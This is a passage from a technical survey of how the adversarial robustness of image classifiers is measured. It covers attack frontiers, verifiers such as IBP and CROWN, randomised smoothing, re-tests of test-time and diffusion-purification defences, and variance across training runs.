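Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence might pass every check on their list, and that some of the strongest defences of the time had not gone through all of them. They also recommend that people other than a defence's developers re-test it. This was rare in 2019, when they counted one paper re-testing existing defences for every ten proposing new ones.

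### Robustness as a curve

Even when AutoAttack works well, it measures robust accuracy at only one budget ε and doesn't show how much further a better attack might lower it. Scionis and colleagues addressed both limitations in July 2026 by using minimum-norm attacks, which give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

Their reference is a pool of seven attack algorithms, each run from several starting points or toward several wrong classes where the algorithm allows it. For each input they keep the smallest successful change that anything in the pool found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier. They score an attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

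index = (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (clean accuracy · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

where ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. For the toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂), the area under the true curve is 0.325. Suppose an attack finds the right distance for every point except (0.5, 0.4), where it finds 0.3 instead of 0.2. Its area is 0.35, and its index is (0.5 − 0.35)/(0.5 − 0.325), or about 0.86.

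Running the whole pool is too expensive for everyday use. Scionis and colleagues built smaller sets of attacks limited to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. A greedy procedure repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the average index most per query. They chose the sets using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images each. The comparison with AutoAttack at 12,000 queries came out as follows:

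| Norm | Index at least as good as AutoAttack's | At least as strong at the usual budget | Average robust accuracy at the usual budget, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Most papers report robustness under the ℓ∞ norm at its usual perturbation budget. In that setting, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger than the new sets, and it used fewer than 7,000 queries per image on these models. The new sets help most under the ℓ2 norm, where they lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy at the usual budget from 20.3% to 15.5%.

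Rankings also depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues ranked models by AutoAttack's results over a range of budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. These shifts probably overstate the problem for an ordinary leaderboard, because most of the CIFAR-10 models had trained against a norm other than ℓ2, and where many models have similar accuracies, a small difference can move a model several places. Under ℓ∞, only one pair of defences in the study changed order beyond the usual budget. A developer who cares about changes larger than 8/255 should still look at the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

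The frontier reflects only the best attacks in this pool. An index of 1 means that no attack in the pool did better, but the attack error can still be large. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that because every attack in the pool follows gradients, a defence that masks gradients can have a frontier far above its true curve.

The same limit applies to a shortcut they propose for comparing a new defence with an established one. They reject the new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below the old one's after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve. But both curves are upper limits on robustness, so a better attack might lower the old defence's curve further and reverse the order.

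### Certificates bound the error from the other side

An attack can show that an input is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the input is safe. A certificate is a proof that no alteration in T(x) changes the model's answer, and a verifier is a program that looks for such proofs. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a verifier sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Fast verifiers are sound but incomplete. They consider a larger set of outcomes than the network can produce, so their proofs are reliable, but they may fail to certify an input that is safe. The share of test inputs without a certificate is therefore at least as high as the true robust error on the test set.

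Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest method. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it, and passes the intervals through one layer at a time. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂, two ReLU units (a ReLU returns its input if that is positive, and 0 otherwise) and the score

h₁ − 2·h₂ − 0.2, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (0.5, 0.4) the score is 0.5 and the correct answer is +. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the intervals are:

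| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| h₂ | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Score | −0.1 | 0.9 |

IBP's lower bound on the score is 0.7 − 2·0.3 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is negative, so IBP gives no certificate. But no input in the square reaches that score, because h₁ is 0.7 only when x₁ is 0.4, and h₂ is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.6. IBP doesn't account for both units depending on the same x₁, and in a deep network the resulting errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

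CROWN keeps that connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. Here x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. The other unit's input, z = x₁ − x₂, runs from −0.1 to 0.3, and over that range ReLU(z) never exceeds the line 0.75·z + 0.075. Substituting the line for h₂ gives

score ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 2·(0.75·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.075) − 0.2 = −0.5·x₁ + 2.5·x₂ − 0.35

This bound is linear in the inputs, so its worst corner is easy to find. At that corner, (0.6, 0.3), the bound is 0.1, which is positive and so proves the point robust. The network's actual score there is also 0.1, so the bound is exact in this example, but in larger networks the lines usually give a bound below the true lowest score.

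With more than two classes, the verifier computes a lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each other class. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) states that an example is certified only if all these bounds are positive. IBP and CROWN are deterministic, whereas randomised smoothing gives certificates that hold with a stated probability. Randomised smoothing belongs with defences that act at test time.

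### How far apart are attack and certificate?

On a given set of test inputs, the two methods enclose the truth:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for training methods that aim at certificates, reports both ends. These are some of its ℓ∞ results:

| Dataset and budget | Training method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
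| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TAPS, which combines IBP with PGD | 35.25% | 35.69% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | about 0% | 98.97% |

For the first four networks, the gap is half a point or less. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the sampling error from 10,000 images is about ±0.9 points, which is larger than the uncertainty about the attack. The gap is narrow because the training loss for these networks uses the verifier's worst-case bound on the score instead of the score at an input that PGD found. Training therefore favours networks whose bounds are tight.

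This greatly reduces accuracy. The certified accuracy is 35.25%, while the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. IBP-style training isn't the best way to get certificates at this budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves it out of one comparison because methods that limit how fast the network's output can change have long done better there. Certified training also uses much smaller networks than the leaderboard's largest models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses a seven-layer network, following recent practice in the field.

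The network in the last row of the table was trained without regard to the verifier. The verifier certified none of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, so the benchmark reports about 0%. The true robust accuracy is very probably near the upper end of the range. On a smaller adversarially trained MNIST network, at the same perturbation budget, an exact solver had found an error only 0.7 points above PGD's. But the certificate adds practically nothing for the network in the last row, as is usual for ordinary adversarially trained networks. In the RobustBench paper, Croce and colleagues rank models by attacks alone because certificates often greatly understate robustness unless they were part of training.

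A good certificate can also limit how far an attack's estimate could be from the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network trained for certification, whose developers had proved that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. The developers' own attack had given an estimate of 96.38%. AutoAttack gave 93.96%, which is at most 0.64 points above the true value on that test set.

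Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the model. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a loose verifier undercounts robust inputs, and that a network trained on IBP's bounds can get a lower score from CROWN simply because the two methods don't match. One can't fairly rank two models by certificates from different verifiers. A verifier's tightness also depends on the norm. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) found that α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also optimises its lines' slopes, gives extremely loose bounds for ℓ2 changes, especially on larger networks. The paper's own method considerably narrows the gap to PGD.

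Robust error estimates based on certificates are subject to sampling error, as are those based on attacks. The proofs cover only particular test inputs and, as Carlini and colleagues stress, imply nothing about other inputs. Urban and Miné add that a tool may be sound only for exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a certificate with a very small margin may not hold for the deployed network.

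### Why is exact verification expensive?

A complete verifier closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. In the small network above, only h₂ can be either on or off within the square. If it is off, x₁ is at most x₂ and the score is at least 0.6. If it is on, the score is at least 0.1. The network is linear in each case, so both minimums are exact, and the smaller one, 0.1, is the true worst case.

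Every additional unit that can be on or off may double the number of cases. Fifty such units allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and image networks can have thousands. Branch-and-bound methods can avoid most of the work by quickly computing a bound for a whole group of cases and skipping the group if the bound is positive. But computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer, so no known method is fast on every instance.

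The time needed for exact verification grows steeply with the perturbation budget. In *E-Globe* (2026), an exact solver averaged 161 seconds per image on ten MNIST images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and far less at 0.01. At the slower rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take more than 18 days on one machine. PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image in the same paper's CIFAR-10 tests. It therefore makes sense to run the attack first and verify only the inputs on which it fails.

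Specialised methods do better on particular attack spaces. *FocusBranch* (November 2026) handles attackers who may change a few pixels by any amount, a limit usually called an ℓ0 budget. It verified 99.8% of candidate cases at three pixels and 98.8% at four, with a time limit of 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network. Over budgets from three to six pixels, it verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases.

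Inputs on which the verifier runs out of time count as uncertified, so in practice even a complete verifier gives only an upper bound on robust error. Some researchers skip complete verification when comparing many models. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) certifies its networks with CROWN alone and reports accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy that complete verification could have certified.

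## How is a defence tested when it acts at test time?

Some defences act at test time by changing the network or its inputs. The attack must then search for adversarial examples against the deployed model, A_test(A_train(S)). Attacking only the trained network tests a different function, so it can overestimate or underestimate the defence's robustness.

The one-number network with score 4·|x − 0.35| − 0.1 shows both errors. It is right at the input 0.5 and wrong only between 0.325 and 0.375. Suppose that A_test rounds every input before the network sees it:

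- **Rounding to multiples of 0.1, with a budget of 0.3.** The attacker can fool the network by moving the input to 0.35. The deployed model is never wrong, because the network only ever receives 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8, and it gets all of these right.
- **Rounding to multiples of 0.12, with a budget of 0.1.** The network is right on every allowed input, but the deployed model is wrong at 0.41, which it rounds to 0.36.

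### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by taking a vote over noisy copies of it. The method comes with a certificate, so one can test it without an attack. Cohen and colleagues train the network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. This matters because noisy images look so unlike clean ones that a network trained only on clean images may classify them badly.

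Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, no alteration with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the vote. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 90% of the time, about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.32.

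The proof looks for the worst network that is consistent with p:

1. Adding δ to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All we know about the network is that it gives the winning label to a share p of the original cloud.
2. The network that loses the most votes from the shift has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with a share p of the original cloud on the near side. That boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x.
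3. After the shift, the share on the near side is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The value of p alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because some networks with the same p change their prediction just beyond R. The toy classifier sign(2·x₁ − x₂) is an example. At (0.5, 0.4) with σ = 0.25, p is about 0.86 and R equals the ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, about 0.27.

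### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p. The chance that this bound is above the true p is at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the label and the radius that the bound gives. Otherwise abstain.

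If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897, and the radius for σ = 0.25 falls only from 0.320 to 0.316. With 90 of 100, the bound is about 0.775 and the radius is 0.19. Even if all 100,000 agree, the bound is slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here.

Certified error at radius r is the share of inputs that the procedure gets wrong, abstains on, or certifies only for a radius smaller than r. As with deterministic certificates, this is an upper bound on robust error, in this case the vote's, because an input has no valid certificate for r if some alteration of size r or less can break it. The bound is often loose, because the real network's boundary may be much farther away than the worst network's.

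The failure probability α is the chance, for each input, that the certifier's random noise gives an unusually favourable count and so produces a false certificate. An attacker can't raise α by searching harder, because a valid certificate covers every alteration within the radius. With α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten, so on average they inflate certified accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

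The certificate describes the ideal vote over all possible noise. The program that answers users takes a vote over only a limited number of noisy copies of the input, and abstains if the leading label isn't clearly ahead. An attacker can therefore make it abstain, even inside the certified radius, by moving the input to a point where two labels are almost tied. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the program abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies and 1% with 10,000.

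The certificate guarantees even less about a single noisy prediction, which Dai and colleagues use to illustrate how smoothing fits their framework. With p = 0.9, a single prediction differs from the vote on one noisy copy in ten, even before the input is altered. After an alteration of size 0.2, well inside the certified radius of 0.32, the vote is unchanged but a single prediction can be wrong nearly a third of the time. Dai and colleagues treat certified error as an upper bound on the error in their game, but this bound applies to the vote, not to a single prediction.

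Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show how much the certificates cost in accuracy. For each radius, they chose the noise level that certified the most images:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for each of the 500 ImageNet photographs certified.

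These radii don't convert well to the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, makes an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95, so these certificates can't cover that budget for any CIFAR-10 image.

### Random steps and missing gradients

Most other test-time defences have no certificate, so testers have to attack them. Croce and colleagues call the two main kinds input purification, which cleans the input, and model adaptation, which adjusts the network's parameters or activations. Both kinds often use randomness or steps with no usable gradient, either of which can make PGD fail even when the model has many adversarial examples.

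*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sets out the standard remedies. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the defence except the random numbers it will draw.

To attack a defence that uses randomness, the attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximises the average loss over the defence's random draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attack draws several sets of random numbers, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean. Suppose a defence adds noise with standard deviation 0.15 to the input of the one-number network. At x = 0.5 the attacker should lower x, but about one noisy copy in six falls below 0.35, where the slope has the opposite sign. A step based on one copy therefore goes the wrong way about one time in six, while a step based on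 the average gradient of 20 copies almost never does.

When a step in the defence has no useful gradient, an attack can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the real defence to compute the output, but replaces that step with a smooth substitute when it computes the gradient. If purification changes the input only a little, the substitute can be the identity function. For example, the defence that rounds to multiples of 0.12 has a true gradient of zero almost everywhere. At x = 0.5, the network receives 0.48, and its slope there shows that the attack should lower x. Steps of 0.05 take x to 0.45 and then to 0.40, which the defence rounds to 0.36, and the model gets that input wrong.

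When a defence runs a long optimisation loop on its input, the gradient may exist in principle but vanish or explode during backpropagation. Athalye and colleagues then search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, so the attack can skip the loop.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" applied these methods to nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obstructing gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. EOT and BPDA are approximations, so an attack that uses them can still fail if it averages over too few draws or uses a poor substitute.

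### Nine defences tested again

In 2022, Croce and colleagues used the same tools on nine newer defences, seven that purify inputs and two that adapt the model. For each one they built a suitable white-box or black-box attack, often testing on 1,000 images, and compared the defended model with the static network underneath it. That comparison is important because several defences start from an adversarially trained network, which would be robust without them. All but one of these CIFAR-10 results use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

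| What the defence does at test time | Reported | Re-measured | Static network | Inference cost | Attack behind the re-measured figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through an equation with stable end points | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× | Auto-PGD on the static network, transferred |
| Corrects activations layer by layer (budget 2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
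| Moves the input to raise the summed loss over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× | Transferred Auto-PGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Moves the input to raise confidence in the current answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× | RayS, which sees only the predicted label |
| Makes predictions agree on two augmented copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Purifies with a trained network in one gradient step | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× | Auto-PGD |
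| Moves the input until a detector rates it as clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Restores the similarity between augmented copies | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× | Auto-PGD with BPDA and EOT |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× | Auto-PGD with EOT |

(The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' own re-run of the original kind of test. The defence's developers had reported 50%.)

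Four defences scored below the static network, though some of these losses are only one or two points and could be sampling error. Four others improved on networks that had little or no robustness. The only large improvement was from 0.0% to 33.7%, and every adversarially trained network in the table does better than that without any test-time step.

Many of the original robustness figures came from adversarial examples computed against the static network. For the defence that corrects activations, its developers thought an attack on the full defence was infeasible. Croce and colleagues ran one by taking the gradient of the final forward pass and ignoring how the corrections depend on the input. Robust accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5% with 20-step PGD, and to 5.6% with Auto-PGD.

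Transferring examples can also overestimate robustness because AutoAttack returns the original image when its attack fails. It fails often against a robust static network, so many of the "attacked" images that reach the defence are clean. The equation-based defence had 60.9% accuracy when tested this way, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the highest-loss inputs that Auto-PGD had found, whether or not those inputs fooled the static network. The same problem arises in the example with rounding to multiples of 0.12. At a budget of 0.1, no input fools the network without rounding, so a tester who transfers the original input, 0.5, finds no error, but the highest-loss input, 0.4, fools the deployed model.

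The defence that raises the network's confidence in its current answer is unlikely to help, because it pushes the input further toward the label the network already gives and leaves the decision boundary where it was. The higher confidence flattens the loss, which hinders attacks that use gradients or scores. Under the RayS attack, which uses neither, accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defence. Transferred Auto-PGD examples lowered it to 63.7% in both cases.

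A defence that slows prediction also slows testing, because an attack has to run the defence at every step. One defence makes prediction 518 times slower. To break it, Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations and averaged gradients over the intermediate images that purification produced. A developer with less computing time might have stopped earlier and reported higher robustness.

### Diffusion models as purifiers

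DiffPure, from 2022, purifies images with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noise into images through many small denoising steps. It adds enough noise to an image to drown the attacker's changes, then runs the denoising steps to recover a clean version. Its developers reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, collected the results of different attacks on it:

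| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.40% |
| The developers' own attack | 71.29% |
| Two later attacks by other groups | 53.52% and 51.13% |
| PGD with full gradients, 200 steps, 20 noise draws per step | 45.83% |

The last attack is their own, tested on 512 images. It computes the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. Doubling the number of steps or draws didn't make the attack stronger, but a different kind of attack might still be.

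BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because it usually treats the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, and that approximation fits them poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers and finds that blurring and JPEG compression stay close to the identity function, whereas diffusion models noticeably change even clean images.

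In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that several attacks meant to use exact gradients had computed them incorrectly. In some code, the backward pass evaluated the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other code omitted some paths through which the input affects the output. With these errors fixed, AutoAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier test. The corrected test used 256 images, so its result agrees with Li and colleagues' 45.83% within sampling error.

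Both figures depend on how one scores a defence that can give different answers to the same input. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that purifying each attacked image once understates the danger, because a real attacker may be able to submit the same image again. If an altered image fools the model in 10% of purifications, one try succeeds 10% of the time and ten tries succeed at least once 65% of the time. A majority vote over ten purifications would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure both ways, with ten purifications per image:

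| Gradients in the attack | Accuracy if any of ten mistakes counts | Accuracy of a majority vote over ten |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Exact | 17.19% | 39.45% |

They call a test with one purification per image statistically invalid, which seems too strong. With fresh noise for each image, the test gives an unbiased estimate of the average chance of a mistake, the usual definition of robust error for a randomised model. This estimate is the right figure for an attacker who gets one try, though 17.19% is closer if the attacker gets ten.

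Exact gradients made an even bigger difference for MimicDiffusion, which builds a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attack has to differentiate it again, which standard software doesn't do by default. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, a majority vote over 128 purifications was correct on 25.78% of attacked images. The model classified only 2.73% of images correctly after all 128 purifications, but that test is very strict, since a model that made an independent mistake on 5% of purifications would almost always fail it.

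The remaining robustness of diffusion purifiers seems to come largely from their randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws as well as the model and concluded that the purifiers do little to remove adversarial changes. The purifiers mostly keep the attacker from finding a direction that works for every draw.

Kassis and colleagues therefore looked for changes that survive the noise. Their low-frequency attack spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This result doesn't replace the ℓ∞ figures, because the attack allows a different set of changes.

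*TARO* (2026) proposes a newer diffusion purifier and reports that it stays substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack, which reduced two standard purifiers' accuracy to 0.0%. That test used 64 images and averaged over 20 noise draws per step, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 draws on CIFAR-10. More draws might lower the new purifier's accuracy too.

### A network with random starting states

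*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a method called oscillatory predictive learning. The network's units are small rotating vectors that pull their neighbours into alignment. Before learning the labels, the network learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. It never trains on adversarial examples, and training took about 1/358 of the computation used for one of the most robust adversarially trained models.

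The defence doesn't purify inputs or adapt parameters, but the vectors start in random positions, so predictions are random and the attack needs EOT. The 76.63% comes from AutoAttack's version for randomised models, with 20 draws per step. This version has two attacks instead of four, both forms of Auto-PGD. Results from other attacks were as follows:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 81.81% |
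| AutoAttack for randomised models, 20 draws | 76.63% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts, 5 draws | 76.10% |
| PGD examples computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, transferred | 70.59% |

The transferred examples were computed without access to the defended network, yet they fooled it more often than attacks with full access. This is a standard warning sign of masked gradients, although Habibi and colleagues point out that Square Attack did worse than the gradient attacks, as it should if the gradients are informative. The transfer result also means that robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger adaptive attacks may lower this figure further.

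They also compare their result with 71.29% for DiffPure, the best earlier figure they list under the same protocol. Li and colleagues had already lowered that figure to 45.83% with an attack that used better gradients, and nobody has published an equally thorough attack on the oscillatory network. The network's clean accuracy is 86.81%, and its robustness depends on a narrow choice of design. When its vectors had four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%.

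## Does one trained model show how good the training algorithm is?

Attacks and certificates both need a finished model to work on, so their results describe that model. In the single-attack game, the defender picks a defence algorithm A before training and wins only if A yields a good enough model with high probability. Leaving clean error aside, these are two different claims:

- **About a model:** R(M) ≤ δ_r for this particular M.
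- **About an algorithm:** if we draw a new training set S and new random numbers r, then R(A(S, r)) ≤ δ_r with probability close to 1.

A company deploying a network only needs to know that this particular network is robust. A researcher proposing a training method claims that the method reliably produces robust networks, and one trained network is weak evidence for that. An algorithm that fails on one run in five still passes a single trial 80% of the time. Even if all five of five runs succeed, the success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. It takes 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that an algorithm succeeds at least 95% of the time.

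Benchmarks usually score one released model. Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench to identify the best ideas for training robust models, but they score submitted checkpoints (saved sets of parameters) one at a time. They measured how much robust accuracy varies with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) of AutoAttack, but not with the seed of the training run. For each entry, Bunzel lists details such as the architecture and any extra training data, but no results from repeated training.

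### How much do training runs differ?

Average robust accuracy can vary very little from one training run to the next. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of one method on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes. Accuracy under PGD stayed between 22.12% and 22.52%.

Worst-case figures can vary much more across seeds than averages do. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trained policies that steer several agents while an attacker alters what they observe. Over three seeds, the average success rate under attack was 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but the success rate in the worst test condition was 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%.

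*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports the most extreme variation. Le and Cao used ordinary training on ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007, a verifier certified an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Le and Cao note that this second standard deviation exceeds the largest improvement in each of 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals.

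That comparison isn't quite fair to the 11 papers, because Le and Cao didn't train their networks to be robust, and the variation was largest at a budget where about half the certificates failed. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. Their result is a good reason to measure the variation, but it doesn't show how large it was in the 11 papers.

Le and Cao also checked whether a "lucky" network stays lucky on other images. For MNIST, the correlation between results on two halves of the test images was at least 0.966, so the lucky networks really were more robust. A claim about how robust one model is can therefore be true even if it is false of the algorithm that trained it. On photographs of the surface of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31 at one budget, but each half had only 50 images, so sampling error may explain part of the low correlation.

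### What counts as part of the training procedure?

The claim about an algorithm is testable only if A_train includes everything the developer does to get from the data to the trained model. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write the whole pipeline as

A_train(S) = Opt(S, HOpt(S))

HOpt searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the learning rate. Opt then trains a model with them. In their experiments with ordinary training, the hyperparameter search caused about as much variation as the random starting weights. Resampling the data caused the most, though much of that was due to the limited size of the test set. Ideally, one would repeat the search for every run, but that takes a great deal of computation. They found that varying as many other sources of randomness as possible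 gets closer to the ideal estimate with about 1/51 of the computation.

Hyperparameters strongly affect the results of adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings behind 21 published methods for CIFAR-10 and found them highly inconsistent. A slightly different weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Switching to the popular optimiser Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0%. A new training objective can therefore appear to beat an old one simply because its developers used better settings.

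A_train also includes the choice of checkpoint and the rule for choosing it, because robust overfitting can change robust error by several points during one run. *Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of ordinary classifiers, treats the validation criterion as determining which model the developer keeps. In adversarial training, that criterion is usually accuracy under some attack, and a weak attack can be misleading. In one of Pang and colleagues' experiments, stopping the inner attack early barely changed accuracy under ten-step PGD (53.6% to 53.2%) but lowered it under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 46.0%.

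If the developer uses test data to choose the checkpoint, the test set becomes an input to A_train. The reported error is then biased downward, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. Suppose 20 networks all have a true robust error of 45%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 10,000 images. Each measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so the lowest of the 20 will be about 0.9 points too low on average. With 1,000 images each, it will be about 2.9 points too low.

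Checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes on the same test images, so picking the one that does best on the test set usually introduces less bias than it would if their mistakes were independent. The bias was only 0.2 points in Rice and colleagues' early-stopping experiment, but even that is enough to affect a close ranking. The bias can be hard to notice when the stopping time is written into the code. For example, the TRADES code stops after 76 passes through the data, one pass after the learning rate falls. Rice and colleagues attribute the published TRADES result largely to using the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

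### Comparing algorithms by their worst cases

In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) compare training algorithms by training several networks with each. Their images come from procedural generators, which are programs that turn a list of numbers describing a scene's lighting, shapes and layout into an image and its correct label. The attacker may choose any list, so the search covers every image the generator can make. They score each network by its worst-case risk, which is its highest error on any of these images, not by robust error.

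Simple-PAT trains on 256 images per step. It draws 32 at random and gets the other 224 from 16 searches that run throughout training. Each search keeps a group of candidate lists and moves it toward the lists on which the network does worst. Every 40 steps, the algorithm restarts the weakest quarter of the searches, judged by how much error they find and how far they are from the others. The four alternatives draw their images at random. Two treat every image equally but use different optimisers, and two emphasise the images with the highest loss.

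The comparison has four steps, which are the same for every method:

1. Train five networks per method on each task, with different seeds. Each network trains on 5.12 million images.
2. Attack each network with six search algorithms, using a million images per search.
3. Test each network on the worst images found for the other 24 networks on the same task. Together, the searches for a task examine 150 million images.
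4. Compare the worst errors of Simple-PAT's five networks with those of each alternative, using a rank test.

The generator makes new images for each run, so the five seeds vary the training data as well as the starting weights. This is closer to what the game requires than retraining on the same CIFAR-10 images. The average worst errors were as follows:

| Task | Random images, better optimiser | Best alternative | Simple-PAT |
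|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angles (degrees) | 43.4 | 37.4 | 27 |
| Finding a chair, simple scenes (cross-entropy) | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |
| Finding chairs, complex scenes (cross-entropy) | 2.50 | 2.23 | 0.87 |
| Human pose (mm) | 742 | 691 | 389 |

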